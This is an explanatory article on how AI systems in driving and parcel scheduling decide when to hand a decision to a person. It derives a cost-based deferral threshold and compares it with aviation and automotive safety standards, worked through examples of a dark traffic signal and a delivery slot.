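# Risk thresholds for handing control from AI to humans in transport and logistics

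## What does it mean for an AI system to hand a decision to a person?

An AI system defers when it passes a decision, or control of a machine, to a person. A car's driving software defers when it signals the driver to take the wheel. Route-planning software defers when it sets a delivery aside for someone at the depot to look at. The designer has to choose in advance which decisions the system will make alone. The simplest rule is a threshold. The software estimates the probability that its decision is wrong, and defers if that probability is above a set value. Where to set that value depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much of a burden it is to ask a person, and how often that person would also be wrong.

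### A junction and a delivery slot

A driverless car reaches a junction where the traffic lights have failed. Its software is programmed to treat the junction as a four-way stop, but a cyclist is edging out and a van has stopped halfway across, and the software cannot determine with much confidence whether the car may go. Driverless cars encountered failed lights on a large scale in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo's account of that weekend, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. Most of the time they just applied the four-way-stop rule, but occasionally a car requested a confirmation check before it moved.

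In a hypothetical case, a parcel company has promised a customer a delivery between 2:00 and 4:00 p.m. At noon, the scheduling software predicts that the van will arrive at 3:50, give or take half an hour. The software can leave the route unchanged, move the parcel to another van, or ask a planner to decide.

A wrong decision at the junction can kill someone, which is irreversible. A missed delivery slot means a second trip and perhaps a refund, and a planner who notices the problem at one o'clock can still fix it. The two decisions differ more in their worst outcomes than in their typical ones. Many bad decisions at a junction lead only to another driver sounding the horn, and a late van matters much more if it is carrying insulin.

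The time available to respond differs just as much. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) compares warnings in aircraft and cars. An airliner's collision-avoidance system alerts the crew 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach and allows them 5 seconds to respond. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds ahead, and the person who receives it is usually not a trained professional. There is more time when a car is stopped at a dark signal, though waiting holds up the traffic behind it, and the planner has hours.

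The harm also affects different people. The cyclist at the junction is not Waymo's customer and never agreed to the risk, whereas the parcel company and the person waiting at home have a contract and can settle a late delivery with money. A company that counted only its own losses would estimate the harm from a late parcel fairly accurately, but its estimate of the harm to the cyclist could be far off.

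Both decisions recur, so requests for human help can pile up. If one crossing in a hundred had led to a request, 7,000 crossings would have produced 70 requests, many in the same few hours. Waymo gives no count, but reports that a spike in requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to congestion on already jammed streets. Repetition also lets a company learn from its decisions, mostly in scheduling, where it knows by evening whether each van made its slot. Serious errors at junctions are too rare for a company to learn much from them that quickly.

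### Forms of deferral

In road vehicles, the oldest arrangement is for the person in the driver's seat to take over. The vehicle issues a takeover request, and the driver must resume steering and braking, possibly at high speed.

Remote staff can advise a vehicle that has nobody behind the wheel. The standard vocabulary comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) separates remote assistance from remote driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle from a distance, while a remote assistant supplies information or advice and the vehicle goes on driving itself. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops because it detects an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.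 The car hands over only the judgement about whether it can drive over the object.

The delivery scheduler would more likely use a queue. The software carries out most of the plan and flags the doubtful slots, which a planner reviews in the order they choose. Under a stricter arrangement, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. This amounts to a threshold of zero, because even the decisions the software is most confident about go to the person.

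Machine-learning researchers use a narrower definition. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) explains that in "learning to defer", which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, either the model or a human expert decides each case, never both. The paper studies a different arrangement, in which the person always decides and the software chooses only what information to show. A planner who sees the software's suggested route beside every flagged slot works somewhere between these two arrangements.

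Ways of handing a decision to a person differ most in what happens when the person doesn't respond. Inagaki's scale of automation, which extends one by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, shows this difference. At level 4, the computer suggests an action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion only if the person approves, while at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7, it acts first and then informs the person. At level 10, it acts without involving the person at all.

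In Inagaki's example of a handover, a lane-keeping system detects from the steering torque that the driver has stopped steering actively, and its design calls for returning control to the driver. At level 5, the system offers the driver control and keeps steering if it gets no reply. At level 6, it announces that it will hand over in a few seconds and does so unless the driver objects, even though the driver may be half asleep. At level 8 or above, it hands over without telling the driver, who finds out when the car drifts towards the edge of the lane.

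Inagaki and a colleague also ran simulations of a car whose cruise control cannot brake as hard as the vehicle in front. One design only alerted the driver, a second alerted the driver and braked automatically if there was no response, and a third braked at the moment of the alert. The alert-only design led to significantly more accidents than either of the others, because simulated drivers were slow to understand the situation after a long uneventful run. This mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect depends on how the researchers modelled attention, so the result is weaker evidence than a test with real drivers.

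Inagaki's work on aircraft gives a more general result. When an alert signals an engine failure during the takeoff roll, either the pilot or the automation must decide whether to abort. Above a speed called V1, an abort may end in an overrun. Inagaki compared the expected loss (the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by the loss it would cause, then summed) with the pilot deciding and with the automation deciding, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who hesitate. When the alert comes far below V1, the pilot should decide, even though pilots are sometimes slow or wrong. When it comes so close to V1 that neither the pilot nor the automation can begin to brake in time, the automation should decide. In between, who should decide depends on the particular probabilities and losses.

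Inagaki and colleagues then tested this in a flight simulator. Some overruns happened when pilots kept full authority, even with a display that showed "Go" or "Abort", and none happened when the computer could take over. Authority here moves from person to machine, the reverse of deferral, but the finding is relevant to both. The better decider can change within seconds, and a rule that defers on uncertainty alone will sometimes hand a person a decision they no longer have time to make.

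### Stopping

A system that should not act and cannot get an answer from a person may be able to stop. SAE calls the result a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. To reach it, the car may halt in its current path, pull out of traffic, or drive itself back to a depot.

Vehicles often stop when they ask a person for help. The car with the bag in front of it stopped before asking, which gave the remote assistant time to look. Stopping at motorway speed is much more dangerous.

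It also causes problems of its own. After the San Francisco outage, the safety researcher Philip Koopman pointed out that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). On that Saturday, many of Waymo's cars did so at once, either where they were or after pulling over with their hazard lights on. Another Fortune article (2025) cites local reporting that they blocked intersections and made the gridlock worse. When a few dozen cars stop, they can be more than a nuisance and block a fire engine. Waymo paused its service and directed the fleet to pull over and park.

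When the scheduler stops, it leaves the existing plan in place. This can still have consequences, because the van keeps driving and time keeps passing. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes more generally between abstaining and deferring. A system that abstains falls back on a default or withholds its intervention, while research on learning to defer usually models how well the human expert performs. A designer choosing between stopping and asking a person therefore needs to estimate both how bad the default is and how well the person would perform.

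### Who must respond at Levels 2, 3 and 4

SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive anywhere a person could). Deferral matters mainly at the middle levels. From Level 3 upwards, SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task. At Levels 3 and 4, the system does this only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for.

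| Level | Who watches the road | Who must respond when the system reaches its limits | Who must secure a minimal risk condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, constantly | The driver, with or without a warning | The driver |
| 3 | The system | A person who is ready to drive, usually in the driver's seat | That person, if a stop is necessary |
| 4 | The system | The system | The system |

At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the person is driving the whole time, so there is strictly no control to hand back. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart for the public, says the person is driving even with their feet off the pedals. Takeover requests in the full sense occur at Level 3, where the person may stop watching the road but must stay receptive to a request. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing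 one. If the person does not respond, the vehicle may stop in its lane as a last resort.

SAE uses a driverless taxi as its example of Level 4. Such a car may ask a person for advice, but its safety cannot depend on getting it. Waymo's car asked for advice at the dark signal so that it could start moving again.

The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 depends on what counts as a proper stop. A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that if any halt counts, even one in a live traffic lane, then a Level 3 car that stops when its driver fails to respond already meets the definition of Level 4, and Level 3 is no longer a separate category. The essay proposes judging the stop by what the vehicle and the road allow, regardless of the driving system's limits. A car with a broken driveshaft may have no choice but to stop in its lane. But if a collision with a deer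 knocks out the sensors and the car stops in its lane because it can no longer find the shoulder, the driving system has failed by that standard, even if it could do no better.

The SAE levels describe the role that the design assigns to each party, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 2 still has the driver's role. The levels don't indicate whether that driver would respond in time. They also don't cover the delivery case, because SAE excludes trip scheduling from the driving task. No standard of this kind specifies who must respond when the parcel company's software flags a slot, so the company has to decide for itself.

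### Dhar's decision automation map

The levels apply to a task that someone has already decided to automate. Vasant Dhar, a professor of information systems at New York University, offered a way to make that earlier decision in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016). He plots tasks on two axes. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than chance the best current systems perform, and runs from a coin toss on the left to purely mechanical problems on the right. The vertical axis is the cost per error. The NYU Center for Data Science describes the axes as how often things go wrong and how bad it is when they do.

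An upward-sloping line called the automation frontier runs across the map. The worse the consequences of an error, the more predictable a task must be before a machine should take it over. High-frequency trading and online advertising fall below the line, where mistakes have minor consequences, and companies had already automated much of both. Predicting diabetes falls above it. Doctors stayed involved because the systems of the time made too many errors and a patient whose case was missed could lose a limb.

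Spam filters sit fairly far to the right and low down. They make plenty of mistakes, but a stray advertisement in the inbox does little harm. Driverless cars sit further right, since the physics of driving is well understood, and much higher up, because an error can do great harm. Dhar thought even then that machines could learn to drive more safely than people do on average. Tasks move right as data and algorithms improve, and up as heavier regulation makes errors more consequential. According to Acronym's newsletter issue *BTS*, Dhar's later book, *Thinking with Machines*, redrew the map as a "trust heatmap" and suggested that 2025 may come to look like an inflection point for AI in transport.

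The map is useful for deciding whether to build a scheduler or a driverless car. It is much less useful for deciding when either should defer to a person, because it gives each task a single point. All 7,000 dark signals in San Francisco fall on the same point, including both the empty crossroads and the one where a cyclist was edging out. Dhar recognised this difficulty and called edge cases, situations new to the machine, perhaps the biggest challenge for systems that learn from data.

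Suppose, hypothetically, that the delivery scheduler is wrong about 2% of its slots. That average could consist of nine slots in ten with a 0.5% chance of error and one in ten with a 15.5% chance. Dhar's map shows the whole task as a single point with a 2% error rate, which the company either automates or does not. With a threshold of 5% applied to each slot, the software keeps the slots below it and a planner gets the rest, provided that the software can distinguish the low-risk slots from the high-risk ones.

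The map also leaves out how often the planner would be wrong and what the planner's time costs, and the formula for a threshold needs both. Doctors keep the diabetes decision because the machine's errors are too frequent and too costly, but neither axis shows how often a doctor would be wrong about the same patient or what the doctor's time costs.

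## How does the cost of a mistake set the point at which a system should defer?

The formula for a deferral threshold uses four quantities: p, the probability that the system's decision in a given case is wrong; L, the loss a wrong decision causes; c, the cost of asking a person, including their time and the delay; and h, the probability that the person gets the same case wrong.

### Deriving the threshold

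If the system acts alone, its decision is wrong with probability p and then costs L, so the expected loss is pL. If it asks, it pays c whatever happens, and the person then gets the case wrong with probability h, so the expected loss is c + hL. Asking is the better choice when

pL > c + hL

Dividing both sides by L gives the threshold:

p > h + c/L

The term c/L is the cost of asking a person divided by the loss at stake. The term h is included because the person's chance of error replaces the system's when the system asks.

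Researchers have derived this comparison in several notations. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives it for a language model that can pass a task to a stronger model. Once the weaker model is ready to answer, it should escalate if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the stronger model's success rate and γ is the cost of escalating. Substituting 1 − p for the weaker model's confidence and 1 − h for q gives the formula above. If asking is free, the threshold is h. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) proves that in this case a system should defer whenever its expected error is higher than the expert's.

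The best-known version is older and leaves out h. In Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a pattern-recognition system can reject an input instead of labelling it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) states Chow's rule on a scale where an error costs 1: the system rejects an input if the probability of the most likely label is no higher than 1 − c. With losses in dollars, the system defers once p reaches c/L. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is never wrong, because rejection has a fixed cost and nothing can go wrong afterwards. When there are only two possible answers, p cannot exceed 50%, so asking is never worthwhile if a request costs more than half as much as a mistake.

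It is sometimes fair to assume that the human helper never makes mistakes. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same rule to language models that can hand a decision to a person, and defines the right answer as whatever that person prefers. This definition makes sense for recommending a film, but not at a junction, where the remote assistant can be wrong about the van.

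The derivation also assumes that a mistake costs the same whoever makes it, and that the system carries out the person's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) studies systems that may correct an expert's answer before acting on it, in which case h becomes the error rate of the corrected answer. The cost c isn't constant either. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), the system asks less readily as the expert's backlog grows. The value of h should come from the cases that reach the person, which may be harder than average. The system also has to estimate p, which is difficult.

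### A delivery slot and a junction

The figures in these two examples are hypothetical. Suppose a missed delivery slot costs the parcel company $40 and a planner's attention costs $2. If the planner never errs, the system should defer when the chance of a missed slot exceeds 2/40, or 5%. If the planner gets 2% of such cases wrong, the threshold rises to 7%. This difference changes the decision for a slot with a 6% chance of failure. Leaving the slot alone has an expected loss of $2.40. Asking a perfect planner would cost $2, but asking the fallible one costs $2.80, which is $2 for the planner's time plus 80 cents of expected loss from the planner's mistakes.

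With the same figures, a threshold saves money for the scheduler described earlier, which has a 15.5% chance of error on one slot in ten and 0.5% on the rest. For every 100 slots, the expected cost is $80 with full automation, $280 if every slot goes to the planner, and $46 if only the ten doubtful slots do.

Suppose a wrong decision at the junction costs $2 million on average and a call to a remote assistant costs $1. If the assistant is never wrong, the car should call whenever its chance of error is above 1 in 2 million. If the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 cases, the threshold rises roughly 200 times, to about 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the assistant's error rate, h. In the table, a call still costs $1 but the loss varies.

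| Loss from a wrong decision | Threshold if the helper is never wrong | Threshold if the helper is wrong 1 time in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 196 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 |
| $2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 9,950 |
| $200 million | 1 in 200 million | 1 in 10,000 |

As L grows, c/L shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches h. Even when the stakes are very high, then, the system should not ask a fallible helper about everything. If a car with a 1 in 50,000 chance of being wrong hands the decision to someone who is wrong once in 10,000 times, a bad outcome becomes five times more likely.

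Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, checked a version of this result on real data. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, a temperature that can harm migrating salmon, and it can defer the decision to an expert reviewer. They prove that deferring a set of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the software on those cases. For the days they chose to defer, they calculated a break-even reviewer accuracy of 93.05%. In the test, deferral began to help at a reviewer accuracy between 90% and 95%. The reviewers were simulated, so the test confirms the arithmetic but does not measure how accurate real experts are.

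### Adding the option to stop

A car can also stop. Suppose stopping is safe but costs $5 in delay. With h at 1 in 10,000, asking costs $201, which is $1 for the call plus $200 for the assistant's possible error. Stopping costs less, so the car should never ask. It should proceed if its chance of error is below 1 in 400,000, where the expected loss from acting is less than $5, and otherwise stop.

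But a stopped car can be hit from behind. If stopping has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the same $2 million loss, it costs $205, and asking is $4 cheaper. If that chance were 0.97 in 10,000, stopping would cost $199 and would again be the cheaper choice. Operators are unlikely to know either risk to within 3%, so the calculation can't reliably show which is better when the costs are this close. It is more useful for comparing a stop in a lay-by with a stop in a live motorway lane, where the risks differ by much more.

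The $5 must also cover the cost of getting the car moving again. If a remote assistant must decide when it is safe to leave, stopping only postpones the $201 cost. Stopping costs little when the doubt goes away by itself, for instance when the cyclist rides off. Shaikh's model includes this effect. Continuing for another step has a cost but brings new evidence, so it can be best to delay asking even when asking looks better than finishing the task alone.

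### Errors with unequal costs

So far, we have assumed that every mistake in a given setting does the same harm. For a car that may have detected something in the road, the harms are very unequal. Braking for a shadow jolts the passengers and risks a rear-end collision, while failing to brake for a child may kill the child.

Cost-sensitive classification deals with such cases. Elkan (2001) explains in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the best action can be the one that treats the less likely possibility as true. For example, a bank may be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. For the car, let F be the cost of braking needlessly, M the cost of failing to brake, and q the probability that the obstacle is real. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − q)F and carrying on has an expected cost of qM, so the car should brake when q is above F/(F + M). If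 F is $20 and M is $2 million, the cut-off is about 1 in 100,000, so the car should brake even when there is a 99.99% chance that the road is clear.

An emergency stop leaves no time to ask anyone. When there is time, each decision needs its own deferral threshold, because the loss from a mistake depends on which decision the system is about to make. Yu and colleagues assign a loss of 100 to missing a dangerously warm day, 3 to a false alarm and 1 to an expert review. If the expert is always right, a forecast of "safe" should go to review when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, while a forecast of "too warm" should go only when that chance is above 33.3%. Similarly, a car that has stopped in front of an object should ask a human much more readily before driving over the object than before staying where it is.

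Their results also show that a system can defer too often. Software that worked without a reviewer and only shifted its cut-off to reflect the unequal costs had an average daily cost of 0.596, where a review costs 1. The cheapest policy, a version of Chow's rule, sent 31% of days to the expert and cost 0.416. One hand-built rule caught 93.2% of the software's errors but sent nearly three-quarters of days to the expert and cost 1.244, about twice as much as never deferring. The costs were illustrative and the data came from one river, but the example is a good reason not to judge a threshold by the share of errors it catches.

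A more complex estimate of p ranked the risky days slightly better than plain confidence did, but led to a higher cost, 0.567. Yu and colleagues point out that this method had to estimate risks near 1% from only 1,195 past days. The thresholds in the junction example are at least a hundred times lower than that.

Costs are also easy to miscount. Elkan criticises a widely used dataset on German bank loans, which assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both refusals should have the same cost. The dataset treats the lost profit of 1 as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but doesn't treat it as a gain when the bank lends to one. A parcel company could make the same mistake by counting a lost delivery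 slot as a cost but not counting a kept slot as a gain. Elkan recommends measuring every outcome from the same baseline, the position before the decision.

The loss can also vary between cases of the same kind. If a late insulin delivery costs $4,000 instead of $40, the threshold for deferring to the fallible planner drops from 7% to 2.05%, just above the planner's error rate.

Arrival times need one more step because a prediction can be slightly or badly wrong. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the loss is the square of the error, a system should defer when the variance of the outcome is greater than the cost of asking. This rule is a poor fit for delivery slots. Suppose a slot runs from 2:00 to 4:00 and arrival times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half an hour. A van due at 3:50 has about a 37% chance of missing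 the slot, while a van due at 3:00 has only about a 5% chance, even though the variance is the same. With a threshold of 7%, only the van due at 3:50 needs a planner. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule, under which a system should defer when the expected loss from acting, however loss is measured, is at least the cost of asking.

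### Putting a price on lives

The $2 million in the junction example includes a price for someone's death. Governments routinely set such prices, though many people find them objectionable. The usual measure is the value of a statistical life, which Legal Newsline's *Federal agency strikes Biden-era value of children's lives* describes as a consumer's willingness to pay for a small reduction in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts it at $14.2 million for a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At this price, a loss of $2 million corresponds to a wrong decision that kills someone about one time in seven. The department's *Revised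 Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) also covers values for injuries, which belong in L too.

These values are partly political. Legal Newsline reports that in 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, then returned to a single value for all ages under the Trump administration. Lisa Robinson, a researcher whose work the commission had cited, objected that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday.

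If the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 times, raising L, the cost of a mistake, from $2 million to $14.2 million only slightly changes the threshold for asking, from a 1 in 9,950 chance of error to 1 in 9,993. The choice of L matters a lot if the assistant is perfect or if the car can stop safely for $5. With the $5 stop, the same increase in L moves the threshold for stopping from a 1 in 400,000 chance of error to 1 in 2.84 million.

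Any threshold above h, the chance that the human makes a mistake, implies a value for L, the loss from a wrong decision, even if the designer never states one. That value is c, the cost of a call to a human, divided by the difference between the threshold and h. For example, a company that pays $1 per call, assumes its assistants never make mistakes and sets the threshold at 1 in 100,000 is treating a wrong decision as a $100,000 loss.

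DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found implied cost ratios of this kind in eight language models. They asked the models to make predictions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, told them how accurate a simple rule was in each case, and let them act or escalate. With no information about costs, GPT-5-mini switched from mostly escalating to mostly acting at an accuracy of 53%, and GPT-5-nano at 91%. By the formula, GPT-5-mini behaved as though a mistake cost about twice as much as asking, and GPT-5-nano as though it cost eleven times as much. Both models come from OpenAI, and across the eight models size did not predict the switching point. When the researchers trained another model, Qwen3.5-9B, to write out the expected-cost calculation, it made the right choice in almost every test. A company that uses such a model therefore has good reason to set the cost ratio itself.

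### Rare catastrophes and uncertain losses

An average taken from experience can miss the worst outcomes. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 wrong decisions at a junction cost $100 in delay and the other one kills someone, a loss valued at $14.2 million. The true average loss is about $14,300, so with a $1 call and a perfect assistant the threshold is about 1 in 14,300. A company that has recorded 500 wrong decisions has a 61% chance of having seen no deaths. If it has seen none and relies on that record, it will set L at $100 and the threshold at 1 in 100. The formula is sound, but the company needs evidence about deaths from outside its own short history, such as accident statistics or simulation.

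Even a correct average may be a poor guide, because many people would consider one crash that kills a hundred people worse than a hundred crashes that kill one person each, and a company might survive many small losses but not a single large one. Risk-averse weighting accounts for this by multiplying the worst losses by some factor before adding them up. This aversion to catastrophe is a good reason to stop more often, but only a weak reason to ask a fallible person more often, because the factor applies to that person's mistakes too. In the junction example, multiplying L by ten lowers the threshold for a safe $5 stop from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 4 million, but lowers the threshold for asking the assistant only from 1 in 9,950 to 1 in 9,995.

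Sometimes nobody knows L to within a factor of ten. If the uncertainty about L is unrelated to p, the formula still works with the mean of L, but the mean may be well above a typical value. If L is equally likely to be $200,000 or $20 million, the mean is $10.1 million. A designer who picks $2 million as a middle figure will set the threshold about five times too high when the helper is perfect. It also helps to try a range of values, as Yu and colleagues did when they varied the cost of a missed warm day from 1 to 500 times the cost of a review. With a perfect reviewer, this moves the threshold for a "safe" forecast from 100%, which means never asking, to 0.2%.

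Another approach is to limit how often the system defers instead of assigning a cost to each kind of error. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) set a maximum share of each class of cases that the system may reject. With both limits at 10%, their method detected 72% of the rarer class in a set of German credit records, against 47% for an older method that treated both kinds of error as equally costly. When they set the older method to treat one error as twice as costly as the other, it detected 83%. This increase suggests that even a rough guess at relative costs is worth using, although detection rates alone don't show which method is better, since a system can detect more by raising more false alarms.

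It makes sense for a depot with one planner to limit review requests. Yu and colleagues prove that when reviews are limited, it is best to send the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each extra review then saves no more than the one before. This ranking depends on L, so the depot still needs some idea of which mistakes cost most.

### People who did not accept the risk

The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. Assuming a perfect assistant, a robotaxi company that expects to pay only $200,000 of a $2 million loss at the junction and ignores the cyclist's share will set its threshold ten times too high.

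Regulators can leave people out in the same way. *Wednesday's Headlines Still Value Life* (Aued, 2026), a news digest citing The New York Times, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency will no longer consider the effect on public health when it regulates air pollution, only the cost to industry. This sets part of L in the formula to zero.

Counting the cyclist's losses in full corrects the calculation, but some people will still object because the passengers get a quicker trip from a risk the cyclist never agreed to, and because enough saved minutes could in principle outweigh the cyclist's life. One answer is to forbid the car to proceed if its chance of error is above a fixed limit, whatever the drawbacks of asking a human or stopping. Charoenphakdee and colleagues describe roughly similar methods in machine learning, which require a minimum accuracy on the decisions a system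 makes alone and then minimize the number of deferrals.

A hard limit is easiest to defend when the system's estimate of p is unreliable. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike anything in the training data. Yu and colleagues require the system to assume at least a 50% chance of error in unfamiliar cases, however confident the software is. If the reviewer is perfect, an unfamiliar case then goes to a person whenever a mistake costs more than twice as much as a review. When they applied the system to ten other river stations, this rule sent every day's case to the reviewer. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers never made a mistake and had unlimited time.

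The human assistant's error rate limits what a risk ceiling can achieve. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in a million for any decision to move the car, but the assistant is wrong once in 10,000 times. If the ceiling applies only to the software, the car may comply by handing the decision to someone more likely to get it wrong. If it also applies to the assistant, the car has to stop, and if stopping carries a 1 in 10,000 risk, no option meets the ceiling. The designer then still has to compare expected losses.

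A ceiling on the risk of each decision also does not limit the total risk. If a fleet crosses 7,000 dark junctions in a day, with a 1 in a million chance of error at each, the chance of at least one wrong decision that day is about 0.7%. Over a year of such days, it is about 92%.

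## What failure rates does transport engineering accept?

Long before driverless cars carried paying passengers, aviation and heavy industry had to decide how often a dangerous failure may happen. They set the limit by severity. If frequency multiplied by loss must stay under a fixed amount, a failure that causes a hundred times the loss is allowed only a hundredth as often.

### Aviation's severity classes

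Certification rules for large airliners sort failures by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and set a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. The US and Europe use the same scale. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers how to calculate the average.

| Class | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
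|---|---|---|
| Minor | A little more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 (guidance only) |
| Major | Much thinner safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The limit falls by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. If regulators wanted the same expected loss from every class, they would have to regard a catastrophe as a million times worse than a minor failure.

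According to the training firm Sassofia (2024), the European rules call a one-in-a-billion failure "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it in the entire working life of all aircraft of one type. The number fits that description fairly well. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour has about a 6% chance of ever happening to any of them. At one in 10 million, the limit for hazardous failures, the fleet would have six such failures on average.

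The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a single failure condition, so it is much lower than the accident rate the industry aims for overall. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the goal for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. A large aircraft has roughly 100 failure conditions that could kill, so each is allowed a hundredth of that total. A driving system with 1,000 ways to kill someone would have to divide its allowed accident rate into smaller shares.

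Besides limiting probabilities, the aviation rules require designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and to ensure that no single failure is catastrophic. Applied to deferral, this principle would rule out a design in which one overconfident estimate of p could by itself lead to a cyclist's death.

### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, grades protective functions rather than failures, using four safety integrity levels. At level 1, a function that works continuously may fail dangerously between once in 100,000 hours and once in a million hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so the range at level 4 is between once in 100 million hours and once in a billion hours.

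For a function needed once a year or less, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed. Suppose a tank would overflow once a year without protection and the company will tolerate a spill once in 500 years. Its shut-off valve may then fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which falls within level 2 (between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000).

A request for human help is also a protective function, and the person's error rate, h, is part of its failure rate. An assistant who is wrong once in 10,000 times would be as reliable as equipment on the border between levels 3 and 4. Process engineers, however, commonly assume that an operator who must respond to an alarm fails about one time in ten. A remote assistance centre differs from a control room, but a company that claims an h of 1 in 10,000 should have data to support it.

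ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers grade each hazard by severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and controllability is how easily people could avoid the harm. The standard's table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives the strictest automotive safety integrity level, ASIL D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below that, ordinary quality management is enough. Steering that could lock at motorway speed would score 3, 4 and 3, so it needs ASIL D.

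Controllability is an assumption about human error. A hazard is rated C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. Each step from C3 towards C1 lowers the standard's required level by one, because the driver is expected to help avoid the harm. Nobody in a driverless taxi can do that, although a pedestrian may still get out of the way. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) argues that automation undermines human control as a main defence against hazards, and that engineers need to rethink controllability where a person and a machine share the driving.

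ISO 26262 also has numerical targets for hardware. At ASIL D, random hardware faults should violate a safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, and at ASIL B and C less than once in 10 million. These targets cover faults such as a broken solder joint or a corrupted memory cell, not the errors of a learned model. A neural network can mistake a cyclist for a signpost even when the chip it runs on has no faults. For software, the standard prescribes development and testing methods but sets no failure rate. An ASIL D rating for a driving computer therefore gives customers no information about p.

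### Harm without a fault

A separate standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers the "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, and harm from misuse that the designer could have foreseen. Low sun, a reflection in a shop window or a worn lane marking can trigger such a failure even when no part of the car is broken.

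The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers address known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it operates. They search for unknown ones through road tests and simulation, then have to argue that the remaining risk is small enough. A deferral threshold can help with a known weakness, such as failed traffic lights, by sending doubtful cases to a person, but it does little for an unknown weakness if the software is confident and wrong.

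More recent standards apply these ideas to AI. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine-learned components. Developers who follow it state what the component must do safely, show that their data covers it, build a safety argument from the evidence and keep monitoring after release. ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and validation of whole automated driving systems, and the American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. None of these standards sets a permitted error rate for a neural network, so the developer has to choose a target and defend it, which requires some test of what risk is acceptable.

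### Tests of acceptable risk

British regulators ask whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". The UK Health and Safety Executive regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable in all but exceptional cases, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If "grossly" means ten times, this has the same effect on a deferral threshold as multiplying L by ten.

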